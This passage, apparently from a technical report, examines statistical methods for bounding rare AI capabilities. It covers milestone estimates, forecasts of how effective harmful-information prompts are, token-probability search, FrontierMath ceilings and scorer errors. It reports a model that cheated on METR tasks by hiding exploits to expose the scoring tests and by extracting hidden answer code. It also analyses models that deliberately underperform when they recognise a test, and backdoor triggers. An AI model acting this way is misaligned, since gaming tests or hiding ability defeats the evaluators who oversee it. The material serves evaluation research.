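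The product is too low because it covers only one way of completing the task. A model might do the steps in another order, skip one, guess an intermediate answer or find an approach the evaluator never considered. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the error is probably larger for open-ended work. Their example is debugging a large program, where a model could sensibly start with any of several faults.

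In the ten-step example, suppose the model also finds a shortcut once in every hundred attempts. Its true success rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the product, and no amount of testing on the ten steps would reveal the difference. The shortcut doesn't invalidate a lower bound, since a second route only makes success more likely. But an evaluator who used the product as an upper bound would report that the model succeeds at most once in 1,000 attempts when it succeeds about once in ninety. The confidence interval would not include this error, because it accounts only for chance variation in the milestone results.

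The product can also overestimate the model's success rate on the route it covers. The tenth step may be easier after a tidy human solution to the first nine than after the model's own work, so even using the product as a lower bound requires some evidence that the prepared states resemble those the model would reach itself.

Multiplying success rates measured separately for each step can also underestimate the true rate when the steps succeed for a common reason. Suppose one session in ten reaches a version of the model that always passes both steps of a two-step task, while the other sessions always fail. If the evaluator opens a new session for every test, each step appears to have a 10% success rate and the product is 1%. The true rate is 10%, because any session that passes the first step will also pass the second. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that the product is a valid upper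 limit if each step's measured rate is at least as high as the chance of passing that step in a real attempt, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. In the example, the 10% measured for the second step matches the average chance of passing it, but is below the 100% chance of passing it after the first.

### What an attacker loses by failing

An upper bound on the success rate of one complete attempt may also poorly predict whether a long campaign will succeed, because an attacker may not have to start again after every failure. In the ten-step example, an attacker who lost all progress with each failure would need about 2,000 step attempts on average to finish, while one who could save completed steps and retry only the current one would need about twenty.

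Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this distinction to the Gemini record. They assume that the forty failures were independent tests planned in advance, that the milestones are the only route, and that the prepared states fairly represent a real attempt. If every failure erases all progress, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 step attempts, with 97.5% confidence. If the attacker keeps all completed steps, this bound holds for only up to ten step attempts. With saved progress and 100 step attempts, the upper limit is 98%, so the record provides practically no assurance.

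Many cyberattacks probably fall between these extremes. An intruder who has stolen a password keeps it when the next command fails, but may lose everything if a defender notices. The evaluator therefore has to decide which failures are recoverable before using a limit on one attempt to derive a limit on a whole campaign.

### Measuring how much help a model needs

A model sometimes fails every attempt at a milestone, and some tasks have no natural milestones. For such cases, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert guide the model. At each turn the model produces several possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability that the model assigned to them. The expert picks the first one that would make progress. If it is in position i, the method charges log₂(i(i + 1)) bits for the help, which means multiplying the estimated success probability by

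1/(i(i + 1)).

Choosing the first action thus multiplies the estimate by 1/2, and choosing the third multiplies it by 1/12.

The expert lets the evaluator explore behaviour that the model would rarely show by itself. Højmark and colleagues found that the method reduces variance, but that its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and bore little relation to the true rates. They used three guided runs per task, with sixteen possible actions at each turn. They left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

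Højmark and colleagues trace the error to the multiplying factor. In importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events, an evaluator makes the event more common, then corrects for this by multiplying by the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the altered procedure. If almost every action the model proposes would work, the expert changes very little and this factor should be close to 1, but the expert method never uses one above 1/2. A model that chose well by itself for ten turns would therefore get an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

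Rescaling the estimates would not solve the problem. Every extra turn adds at least one bit, even if the model only has to print a short message. An evaluator could therefore add trivial steps to an easy task until it needed as many bits as a very hard one, even though the two tasks would have very different success rates.

The method also requires an expert to read many possible actions at every turn, and it ranks them by token probabilities, which an evaluator with a plain query interface cannot see. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting other techniques for simulating rare events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which copies the runs that have made the most progress and divides each run's statistical weight among its copies. An evaluator who could save and restore a model's working environment might use this technique without token probabilities, but would need a measure of progress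 that did not favour one route.

### Extrapolating from the most effective prompts

Attackers can also vary their prompts, and they need only one that works. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how effective the best prompt among many thousands would be by testing far fewer. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. This is the success probability p for that fixed prompt. In their formulas, n is the number of prompts, not the number of attempts per task.

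They convert each elicitation probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%.

Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to predict rare floods, shows that the largest values from many kinds of data tend toward one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts above a high score Q falls exponentially as Q rises. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

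log(share of prompts scoring above Q) = aQ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. With 1,000 prompts, these ten scores cover roughly the top 1%.

The best of n prompts should score about as high as the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. To forecast it, set the share equal to 1/n:

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) is −log n, the solution is

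Q = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). The published solution has log n − b in place of log n + b. This does not follow from the previous line and appears to be a sign error.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. A line through these points has a = −4.61 and b = −13.8, so each further tenfold increase in prompts raises the threshold by another 0.5.

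| Number of prompts n | Score Q | Elicitation probability of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

With the wrong sign, the formula would give 99.6% for 100,000 prompts. The evaluator can catch this error by checking the formula against the fitted data at 1,000 prompts, where it would give 98.9% instead of the known 1.1%. With the correct sign, −log p for the best prompt falls as a power of n. The pass@k curves have the same form, but they show the effect of adding attempts at fixed tasks rather than new prompts.

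### How accurate the prompt forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, they had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 prompts. They measured how likely each prompt was to get a particular harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (before training as assistants). They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among another 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they made the same forecasts with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

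The average error was 1.7 powers of ten for the line, a factor of about 50, and 2.4 for the log-normal model, a factor of about 250. With 1,000 prompts instead of 100, the line's average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3, while the log-normal model's barely improved.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were therefore much closer than the average error, but some were wrong by a factor of thousands.

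The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The method does not yet provide such a bound, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for later work. Fitting only ten points also makes each forecast sensitive to which prompts are in the test set.

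They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a user tries each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to work. With 10,000 prompts that each have a 0.03% chance of working, it is about 95%. The line's average error on this measure was 1.3 powers of ten with 1,000 test prompts, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal model.

In a further test, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 sets of background instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. They forecast the highest probability that it would answer a multiple-choice question with a misaligned option, such as one that increased its own power. The average error was 5 percentage points for the line and 12 for the log-normal model. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations.

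### What a plain interface allows

Most of these experiments used the token probabilities that the models assigned to a chosen answer, which give even tiny elicitation probabilities without sampling. An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate each probability by repeated sampling. A prompt that never succeeds has an observed rate of zero and therefore no finite score. If every prompt fails every time, which is when the evaluator most needs the method, there is no line to fit.

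Jones and colleagues tested the sampling version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and 100 answers to each. They raised this to 500 on topics where fewer than ten prompts had succeeded. The average error was 17 percentage points, or about a factor of 1.5. Both figures can be right only if many of the probabilities were substantial, so the result is weak evidence about very rare successes.

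Random variation in sampling also distorts the choice of the ten highest scores. Suppose all 1,000 prompts have the same elicitation probability of 1%, and the evaluator draws 100 answers to each. By luck alone, the ten most successful prompts will probably show rates of 4% or more. A line fitted to them would wrongly predict that a larger set contains still better prompts. The evaluator can reduce this error by drawing fresh answers to the leading prompts before fitting the line. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on prompts unlikely to reach the top ten.

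The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, regardless of how the evaluator measures the probabilities. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same generator and did not study attackers who adapt their prompts after each refusal. A developer can sometimes sample prompts from real users, but a foreign evaluator usually has to invent them. The forecast would then describe what happens if the evaluator keeps writing prompts the same way, which could be far from what a skilled attacker would achieve.

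A test set may miss the most effective prompts even when it comes from the same source as the larger set. If one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that always works, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted through them could badly underestimate the highest score among 100,000 prompts.

### Bounds from token probabilities

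An evaluator with access to token probabilities can establish a lower bound on the success rate p without seeing the model succeed in ordinary sampling. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a harmful answer begins with a token that has a probability of 0.002 and continues with three tokens that each have a probability of 0.5, the model produces it with probability 0.00025, so p is at least 1 in 4,000. The evaluator can raise this bound by finding other harmful answers and adding their probabilities.

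Nazeri and colleagues turn this idea into a search through the tree of possible answers. They treat an answer as harmful once any harmful text appears, whatever follows, so the search can stop there and count the probability of every continuation. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer at every stage, because answers the search has not reached can only add to it. If the token probabilities are correct, the bound is certain to hold, unlike a 95% confidence limit. It applies only to the chosen prompt, scorer and sampling settings.

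The tree is much too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations to decide where to look. They average the activations for 64 harmful answers and for 64 harmless ones, and take the difference between the averages as a direction that points toward harmful content. The search favours branches that are fairly probable and whose activations lie close to that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search will miss harmful answers and the bound will be lower than it could have been, but the bound will still be valid.

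They tested the method on small open-weight models with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. For a request for dangerous information to Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, so the lower bound on the success rate was zero and the upper bound was between 4% and 5%. The search gave lower bounds from about 4 × 10^−19 to 6 × 10^−7, depending on the temperature and on how many of the most likely tokens the model could choose from. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar request, the highest lower bound was 3 × 10^−14, and at the lowest temperature the search found no harmful answers.

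Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the model cannot be certified as safe because they found harmful answers. That is correct if safety means that such answers are impossible, but most of these bounds are too small to matter in practice. A rate of 6 × 10^−7 is about one success in 1.7 million attempts, which a large automated campaign might reach. At 3 × 10^−14, an attacker would need more than 30 trillion attempts on average. The true rates could be much higher, and the search does not lower the upper limit on them. The scorer only checked for words from a short list, so an answer it counted as harmful was not necessarily accurate or useful.

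The approach suits short answers much better than long tasks. If a model carries out an attack in 10,000 tokens and assigns each token a probability of 0.9, that exact transcript has a probability of about 10^−458. The model might still succeed often, because an enormous number of slightly different transcripts would also work. A search that adds up the probabilities of individual transcripts could never find enough of them to give a useful bound.

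An evaluator cannot do these calculations through a plain query interface, because it returns only text. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which gives a developer a reason to withhold those probabilities from a foreign rival. If the developer has released the weights, the evaluator can run the model and read everything the search needs.

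Some services return probabilities for the most likely tokens, but the evaluator then has to trust those numbers. The evaluator can check a reported probability of 10% by sampling and counting how often the token appears, but cannot check a probability of one in a billion that way, and the bound on a very rare answer may depend on a probability that small.

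## What an apparent ceiling measures

A model's pass@k curve flattens when its remaining successes are too rare to appear in the number of attempts an evaluator can run. Evaluators can easily mistake the level where it flattens for the most the model can do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimates such levels for models tested on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The study used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level.

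### Thirty-two runs and an estimated cap

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. It also graded 16 runs that OpenAI had made with ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web. The study's pass@N is pass@k with N runs, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Runs N | GPT-5 pass@N | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent pass@N | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
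| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

On FrontierMath, each doubling of the number of runs raised GPT-5's pass@N by about one point less than the previous doubling had. On some other benchmarks, pass@N had grown in proportion to log N, so every doubling added the same amount. If FrontierMath had followed that pattern, GPT-5 would eventually have solved everything. Extending the decline seen on FrontierMath gives another half point at 64 runs and nothing afterwards. Epoch AI allowed for gains to continue slightly longer and put the cap below 50%.

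The cap depends on how fast the gains continue to shrink. If each gain were 0.7 times the one before, which also fits the table fairly well, the curve would level off at 49.7%. At 0.75 times, it would level off at 50.7%. If every further doubling added one percentage point, GPT-5 would pass 50% at 512 runs and keep rising. Epoch AI acknowledges that the data cannot rule out a curve that grows very slowly without limit.

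As a check, it picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. The earlier bound for tasks without successes puts a 95% upper limit of 26% on the share of the 125 that GPT-5 would solve in 100 attempts each, which is about 32 problems, or 11% of the benchmark. The sample also excluded 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but another model had solved, and these were probably the ones GPT-5 was most likely to solve with more attempts.

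Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 would need about 709 attempts for a 50% chance of solving a problem like the earlier example, with ten steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right. There is an 88% chance that its first 132 attempts would all fail, but the study would count such a problem as within reach.

### A ceiling for one set of tools

Epoch AI pooled these 48 runs with 79 others, by models from several developers. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. To estimate where the pooled figure would level off, Epoch AI added seven points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, assuming they would solve entirely different problems. It added six more for the remaining models, which it had no good way to predict, and arrived at a cap of 70%. It describes this part of the study as guesswork.

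Most of the models solved much the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved by at least two groups. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems. This is probably because only ChatGPT Agent could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure published results.

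ChatGPT Agent began two points behind GPT-5 and was four points ahead after 16 runs. If its gains kept shrinking by a point per doubling, it would level off at about 55%. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5 would therefore have reported a ceiling that was partly due to the missing search tool. The comparison is only suggestive, because ChatGPT Agent differs from GPT-5 in more than its tools. Isolating the effect would require testing one model with and without search. Search also seems to have helped in a later case. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem in Tier 4, the research-level set, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint.

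The apparent ceiling also depends on other settings. Epoch AI meant to run GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its software ran it at medium, and it acknowledges that the cap could be a few points higher at high effort. It also gave GPT-5 ten times the usual token budget, because the model had exceeded the usual one on 3% of problems. A curve can also flatten because a model deliberately underperforms.

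### Failures that belonged to the benchmark

When it estimated the cap, Epoch AI assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, which it considered conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It released the revised benchmark on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revision corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

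A correct answer will usually be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so errors in the benchmark probably account for part of GPT-5's apparent ceiling. If errors were equally common among solved and unsolved problems, about four of the ten retried problems would be faulty. The true number is probably higher, because faulty problems are more likely to go unsolved. Excluding four would leave six problems in the check, and the upper limit on the share of sound problems that GPT-5 could solve in 100 attempts would rise from 26% to 39%.

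Whether old runs can be rescored depends on the kind of error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two repairs from January 2026. Epoch AI corrected a grader error by regrading stored answers, but it had to run the stronger models again on a problem that was misstated. After the June revision, Epoch AI published new scores for "a selection of notable models", according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Neither those posts nor the list of changes mentions the 32 runs of GPT-5. The 46%, the 57% and both caps therefore still apply to the uncorrected problems.

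### Ceilings and successors

Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old benchmark in a single run, a level that GPT-5 was expected never to reach in any number of runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published with the corrected problems in June, reported a score of 87% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same tiers. That is well above the pooled cap of 70%, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the corrections raised scores generally.

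None of this refutes the October study, whose title limits the claim to the models of the time. But the study also presented its count of problems solved at least once as an indication of future performance, on the reasoning that if a model can solve a problem occasionally, later models will solve it reliably. Epoch AI proposed testing this by checking how much of any later gain in scores came from problems that some model had already solved.

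Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models had solved nine of the benchmark's 48 private problems at least once by October 2025. That number had reached 13 when GPT-5.2 Pro took the test. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four others, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Most of its score came from greater reliability on problems that models had already solved, which supports the reasoning behind the pooled count. But its 15 solutions also exceeded the nine that all models together had reached by October. The pooled count had risen to 20, or 42%, by the time of GPT-5.4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected problems in June.

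A list of problems that a model has solved at least once is therefore a reasonable guide to what the next model will solve reliably, but the next model may well solve problems missing from the list too. A government that relied on a ceiling measured in October would have needed a new measurement within months.

### False successes

A scorer can also pass attempts that failed. If it wrongly passes a fraction ε of failed attempts, a model with success probability p appears to succeed with probability p + (1 − p)ε. With p = 0 and ε = 1/1,000, the apparent pass@1,000 is

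1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%.

If the scorer sometimes accepts wrong answers, a model with no ability can produce the same curve as a weak model that improves with more attempts. To keep the chance of any false success in k attempts below 5%, the scorer's false-positive rate must be below about 0.05/k, which is one in 20,000 for k = 1,000. Few evaluators measure their scorers that precisely.

The calculation assumes that scoring errors occur at random across attempts. If one task in 1,000 instead has a broken test that accepts anything, the average error rate is the same, but the false successes add only 0.1 percentage points to pass@k, however large k is. So the evaluator has to know how errors are spread over tasks as well as how common they are.

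Taking more samples does not help an evaluator tell true successes from false ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about unit tests and language models used as judges, and contrasts them with proof checkers, which accept only valid proofs. Suppose that p, the chance that an attempt is correct, is one in 10,000, and ε, the chance that an incorrect attempt passes, is one in 1,000. About one pass in eleven is then genuine, whether the evaluator makes ten thousand attempts or ten million. The evaluator can find the genuine passes by inspecting them all, which is feasible because there are few.

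An error rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed set of checks, and advises measuring the error rate again whenever the model changes. It also warns that adding AI judges can increase the number of wrong answers accepted if the judges share blind spots. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a certain kind of wrong answer, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75% of the time.

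FrontierMath is well protected against lucky guesses because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. A model can still reach a right answer by a method that the task was not meant to test. Epoch AI reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, judged the models' solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. OpenAI's models may also have seen problems before, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and solutions. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% on those whose solutions Epoch AI held back. On Tier 4, it scored 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

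### When the model cheats

Some false successes occur because the model cheats. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts such attempts.

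| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

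The same choice affects the success rate on a single task. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model solves the task honestly 10 times, fails honestly 30 times and cheats 60 times. Its success rate is 10% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The corresponding pass@10 is 65%, 94% or almost 100%.

Counting cheating attempts as failures gives a sound lower bound on honest ability. It cannot support an upper bound, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Treating those attempts as missing assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The best course is usually to close the shortcut and run the task again. METR adds that prompts and task wording may influence how often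 a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different rates from the same model.

An evaluator concerned about cyberattacks should not simply discard the cheating either. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a hacking skill, even though it doesn't show whether the model can do the intended task.

### Whether success at large k counts as ability

Even when every success is genuine, researchers disagree about what it means for a model to solve a problem once in a thousand attempts. The disagreement matters for predicting what further training would bring out. If pass@k at large k set a limit on what training could achieve, an outside evaluator could estimate that limit by sampling alone.

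Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for a limit of this kind. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts many problems, a program marks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

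In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model had not solved. They conclude that this training makes a model find solutions more reliably without adding new ones, and they treat the base model's pass@256 as a proxy for the upper limit. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, does exceed that limit.

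This result may be less useful to a foreign evaluator than it first appears, because developers usually serve the trained model rather than the base model. If training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, the evaluator's curve will flatten below the level the base model would reach. Whoever holds the base model could also train it differently.

Critics doubt that a success at large k shows any reasoning. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K arithmetic problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, five of six did, after they left out one ambiguous case.

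Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought) are correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

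Their explanation is that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning, so rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. But the training made little difference on two easier sets, where the base model already reasoned correctly within a few tries, and none on Minerva.

The judge also makes errors, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a main limitation. If a model guesses the right answer once in 1,000 attempts and the judge approves one flawed chain in ten, the model's CoT-Pass@1,024 is about 10% even if none of its reasoning is sound. The judge may also reject correct but untidy reasoning, which would lower base models' scores in particular. The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because a base model can often reach right answers through flawed reasoning and still produce one sound solution among its many attempts, which is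 all that the hand checks required.

This criticism matters little for many dangerous tasks. An exploit either works or does not, and an attacker does not care whether the model's explanation of it was logical. Yue and colleagues also note that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Sound reasoning matters more when the evaluator wants to infer from one success that the model could handle a different task.

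### A limit that moves

In the preprint *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) vary both the number of attempts k and the number of rounds T in which a model may use a tool during each attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, a model has to search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, more attempts can't provide the second step unless the model guesses correctly or already knows one of the facts.

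Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions. They then tested it and the base model on 100 new questions that each needed two linked searches, with 64 attempts per question. With one attempt, the base model scored slightly higher, at 36.3% to 33.5%. With 64, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and missed one that the base model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extended what the model could do, contrary to the earlier findings on mathematics.

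The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If training had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would have occurred 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three questions that the other did not. The base model may also be able to solve a question it failed 64 times, since a question with a 1% chance of success per attempt would go unsolved 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues themselves find that training mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, which suggests that the base model might have solved the same questions with more attempts.

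Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with a third model, which Zhai and colleagues trained to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine test questions that the imitation-trained model missed, while the reverse was true of only one. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This shows that the training method affects pass@64, but not that reinforcement learning can exceed the base model.

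*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports raising both pass@1 and pass@256 above the base model's in three model families. Its method uses repeated sampling to find problems that the base model can barely solve or cannot solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The teacher's help resembles distillation, so the result is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found. The result also means that a developer can use the apparent ceiling to choose what to train on next.

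Much of the dispute comes from treating a ceiling at some finite k as a limit on ability. As Yue and colleagues concede, even random text would contain a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so success at unlimited k can't distinguish a capable model from an incapable one. A rare success is informative only if it beats chance. One working program in 1,000 samples does, but one correct AIME answer in 1,000 is about what random guessing would produce. Neither rate limits what the model would do after different training. The base model's pass@256 is best read as evidence of what ordinary reinforcement learning could soon make reliable, which is a lower bound on what the developer could achieve.

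### Recognising a success

An attacker also has to pick out the one success among a thousand attempts. Yue and colleagues deliberately set this difficulty aside because they wanted to know which problems a model could ever solve, not how useful it would be.

Suppose a model produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, and the attacker's quick check wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. Ten thousand attempts would yield about ten working attacks and 100 duds that also pass the check. If the attacker has a copy of the target software, they can try all 110 in an afternoon. If they can only test on a live network, the duds will probably alert the defenders first. If each trial were a laboratory procedure that takes weeks, the attacker would need about eleven trials on average to find one that worked.

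More attempts would leave the proportion unchanged, but a check that made a tenth as many errors would raise the share of working attacks from one in eleven to one in two. An evaluator who reports a high pass@1,000 should therefore say how an attacker would check the results and how many wrong answers the attacker could tolerate trying.

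## Concealed ability and control of the endpoint

The bounds in earlier sections count every failed attempt as evidence that the model is unlikely to succeed. A model that deliberately underperforms breaks that connection. Take a model that could complete an attack on 80% of attempts but hides this ability on 99.9% of them, independently each time. The success probability the evaluator can observe is

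p = 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008.

An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has a 45% chance of seeing no success, and needs about 3,740 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Repeated sampling can therefore expose a model that hides its ability imperfectly. But the evaluator can estimate only the product of how often the model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. An honest model that succeeds once in 1,250 attempts would have the same pass@k at every k. The difference matters if somebody later removes the concealment, for example by fine-tuning, because the concealing model would then succeed on four attempts in five, while the honest model would be no better than before.

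The figure of 3,740 also depends on the model deciding separately on each attempt whether to conceal its ability. If it decided once for each account, even a million attempts from one account would almost certainly not reveal the ability.

A model that hides the ability whenever it recognises the task has p = 0, so it fails at every k. After 10,000 failures, the evaluator would correctly calculate a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on its success rate. That limit would apply only when the model recognises the task, and would not bound what it could do for a user whose request it did not recognise as a test.

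The likelihood ratio from the section on single tasks leads to the same conclusion. A model that can't do the task fails n times in a row with probability 1, and so does a model that always recognises the task and conceals its ability. The ratio is 1 for every n, so the failures don't change the odds of inability versus concealment. The evaluator has to judge between the two from other evidence, such as the developer's incentives or the model's results on similar tasks.

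Concealment can also make pass@k on a set of tasks level off below what the model can do. Suppose a model could succeed 80% of the time on each of 100 tasks, but it recognises 60 of them and deliberately fails those every time. Its pass@1 is 32%, its pass@10 is 40%, and the curve then stays flat. A fitted distribution that allows for impossible tasks would match these results very well and put 60% of the tasks in the impossible group.

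### Abilities that appear only on certain inputs

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a formal version of the problem. The single-author preprint considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. If a fraction ε of the evaluator's inputs are triggers, m independent inputs all miss them with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

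For ε of one in a million and 100,000 inputs, this is 90%.

| Share of inputs that are triggers | 1,000 inputs all miss | 100,000 inputs all miss | Inputs for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically never | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 3,000,000 |

This is the formula behind the rule of three, with inputs in place of attempts. If the trigger is a property of the prompt, 100,000 attempts with the same prompt test only one input. More attempts would never reveal the ability, but rewording the prompt might.

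Srivastava goes on to bound how wrong an evaluator's estimate of the risk in real use must be. Let δ be the share of real inputs that are triggers and L the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any method of estimation, the expected error in the worst case is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If triggers make up half of real use and always cause harm (δ = 0.5, L = 1), with ε and m as before, the bound is 11 percentage points. A direct calculation of the choice between the safe and unsafe models gives about 24 points, so the published bound is correct in this case but loose.

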